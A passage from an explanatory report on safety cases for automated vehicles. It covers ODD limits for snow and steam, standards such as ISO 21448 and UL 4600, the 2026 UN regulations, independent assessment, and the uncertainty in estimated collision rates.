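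If the ODD includes snow, the main problem is how often the car meets pedestrians in it. Suppose it snows heavily during 1% of the fleet's driving hours. At 20 pedestrians an hour, a car then has an average of 0.2 encounters in heavy snow per driving hour, 200 times as many as with steam. To stay below 1 collision in 10 million hours, it could hit at most one in 2 million of the people it meets in snow. By the 3/*T* reasoning, the team would need 6 million encounters in snow without a collision to show this. It has little chance of doing so before the next winter, even if the retrained detector is good enough.

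Restricting the ODD is the natural choice here because the car can usually recognise snow in time. If the restriction prevents 99% of the encounters, 0.002 per hour remain, mostly when snow starts during a trip. The limit is then one person hit per 20,000 such encounters, and the team has to test in snow whether the car stays within it. In a city where the service can't stop for every snowfall, the manufacturer has to either improve the sensors and the network until the evidence is sufficient or not offer the service in winter.

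### Where the documents leave discretion

Under ISO 21448, the team chooses the rationale and the limit. According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, the standard promotes quantitative acceptance criteria, but clauses 6, 7 and 9 do not require quantifying the risk. At the end of the process, the company reviews the results and presents an argument that the function is safe, which is the basis for recommending its release.

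ISO/PAS 8800 gives the AI team less freedom. According to Hawkins, this team has to justify why its refined requirements are reasonable. In the steam example, it would also have to report that the detector misses 5% of people in steam. The vehicle-level team would then decide whether the car can tolerate that.

UL 4600 also lets the team set its own level of acceptable risk but requires an independent assessment of the safety case. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* that the standard contains criteria for judging a safety case but no process for building one. Two companies could therefore present the steam problem very differently and both pass.

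Loba and colleagues recommend separating the risk argument, which covers how the measures reduce the risk, from the confidence argument, which covers why anyone should believe the risk argument. In the steam example, the risk argument is that the other sensors detect 90% of the people the camera misses. The confidence argument must include where the 90% comes from and whether the tests covered cold nights with dense steam.

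They also recommend independent reviews and a search for "defeaters", reasons an argument might be false. A good defeater for the steam calculation is that the camera and the lidar might fail together. An assessor can raise it without a better estimate than the team's, by showing that the risk would be five times as high at 50% and that the team has not ruled out that figure.

How much this helps depends on how independent the assessor is. An assessor from another department did not design the detector but may still report to the manager who promised a launch date. An outside assessor is more independent, although the manufacturer usually pays them. Both need access to the test data and the authority to withhold approval.

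### What regulators ask for

Regulators increasingly require safety cases too. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to adopt it.

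Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected this to take about a month, which conflicts with the official notice.

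Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the drafts require a manufacturer to show, through a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence, that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case. Regulators also audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, so a team that dismisses a generated scene as impossible may have to defend that decision to them.

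Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the global draft prescribes no single performance metric. Comparing the car with a careful driver can still settle some cases. A careful driver slows down before a cloud of steam that hides the road, so a car that drives into it at full speed falls short of that standard, whatever collision rate the team estimates.

Inspectors will need help to apply such general rules consistently. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a guidance document dated 13 November 2026 whose topics include the structure of the safety case. The site also lists a proposal from Japan to examine end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to the driving decision. Such a model may have no separate pedestrian detector, so a team could not measure the 5% in the steam calculation and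 would have to test the whole car's response.

Some laws refer directly to ISO 21448. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* reports that the UN's automated lane keeping regulation, No. 157, requires assessors to be competent in the standard. Germany's rules on autonomous vehicles treat compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. The EUR-Lex version of the EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles calls for documentation from manufacturers that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks.

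The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving systems. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked for comments on the draft and explained that a country that cannot adopt the final version can tell the UN why. In July 2026, NHTSA began updating its own voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases.

Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, warned in its reply to the proposal that a safety case without independent evaluation could become a "documentation exercise". American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly investigates once they are on the road. Consumer Reports also asked how anyone would measure whether a system is equivalent to a careful human driver. Both objections are fair. The UN rules include an outside review of the safety case, but a country that required the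 safety case without the review would lose most of the benefit.

### Numbers that nobody has measured

A critic could say that the steam calculation only looks precise, because the team multiplies four numbers and the result is a guess if any of them was guessed. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* makes a similar objection to the annex in ISO 21448, which assumes that most of the factors are known from field data. The paper adds that these factors depend on the system. Even the number of encounters changes with the routes the car chooses, so data from human drivers may not apply.

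Measuring the factors takes a lot of work. In 1,000 staged encounters with people in steam, the camera would miss about 50. If the other sensors missed five of those 50, the best estimate of their miss rate would be 10%, but the true rate could be as high as about 20% with 95% confidence, so the collision rate could be twice the estimate. The share that ends in a collision, given as 20%, is even harder to measure, because nobody can stage collisions with people and a simulation depends on assumptions about how pedestrians react.

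The usual reply is that reviewers can challenge such numbers once they are written down. An engineer who says "the lidar will catch it" also relies on an estimate of how often the lidar fails, but one that nobody can check. If the safety case gives the figure of 10%, a reviewer can ask for the test results. The team can make the review easier by also stating the value at which its decision would change. If avoiding the streets with steam vents is the only measure, the car exceeds the budget once the other sensors miss more than 20% of the people the camera misses. The staged test could barely rule that out, so a reviewer would have good reason to ask for more test encounters or for the monitor as well.

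This reply is convincing only if someone outside the team can read the argument and act on it. Loba and colleagues observe that manufacturers often publish safety reports without a coherent argument, and that the truck developer Aurora has published the structure of its argument without the evidence. Readers of such documents can't find the 10%, so they can't dispute it.

Field data would give outsiders another way to check a manufacturer's claims. Consumer Reports wants manufacturers to report how far their systems have driven as well as how often they crash. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day covers 3.65 million hours a year. If a manufacturer claims at most one collision with a pedestrian in steam per 10 million hours, and the claim is true, the fleet would have two or more in a year no more than about 5% of the time. If the sensors share a weakness and the team has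 taken no measures, the fleet would have about 18 such collisions a year.
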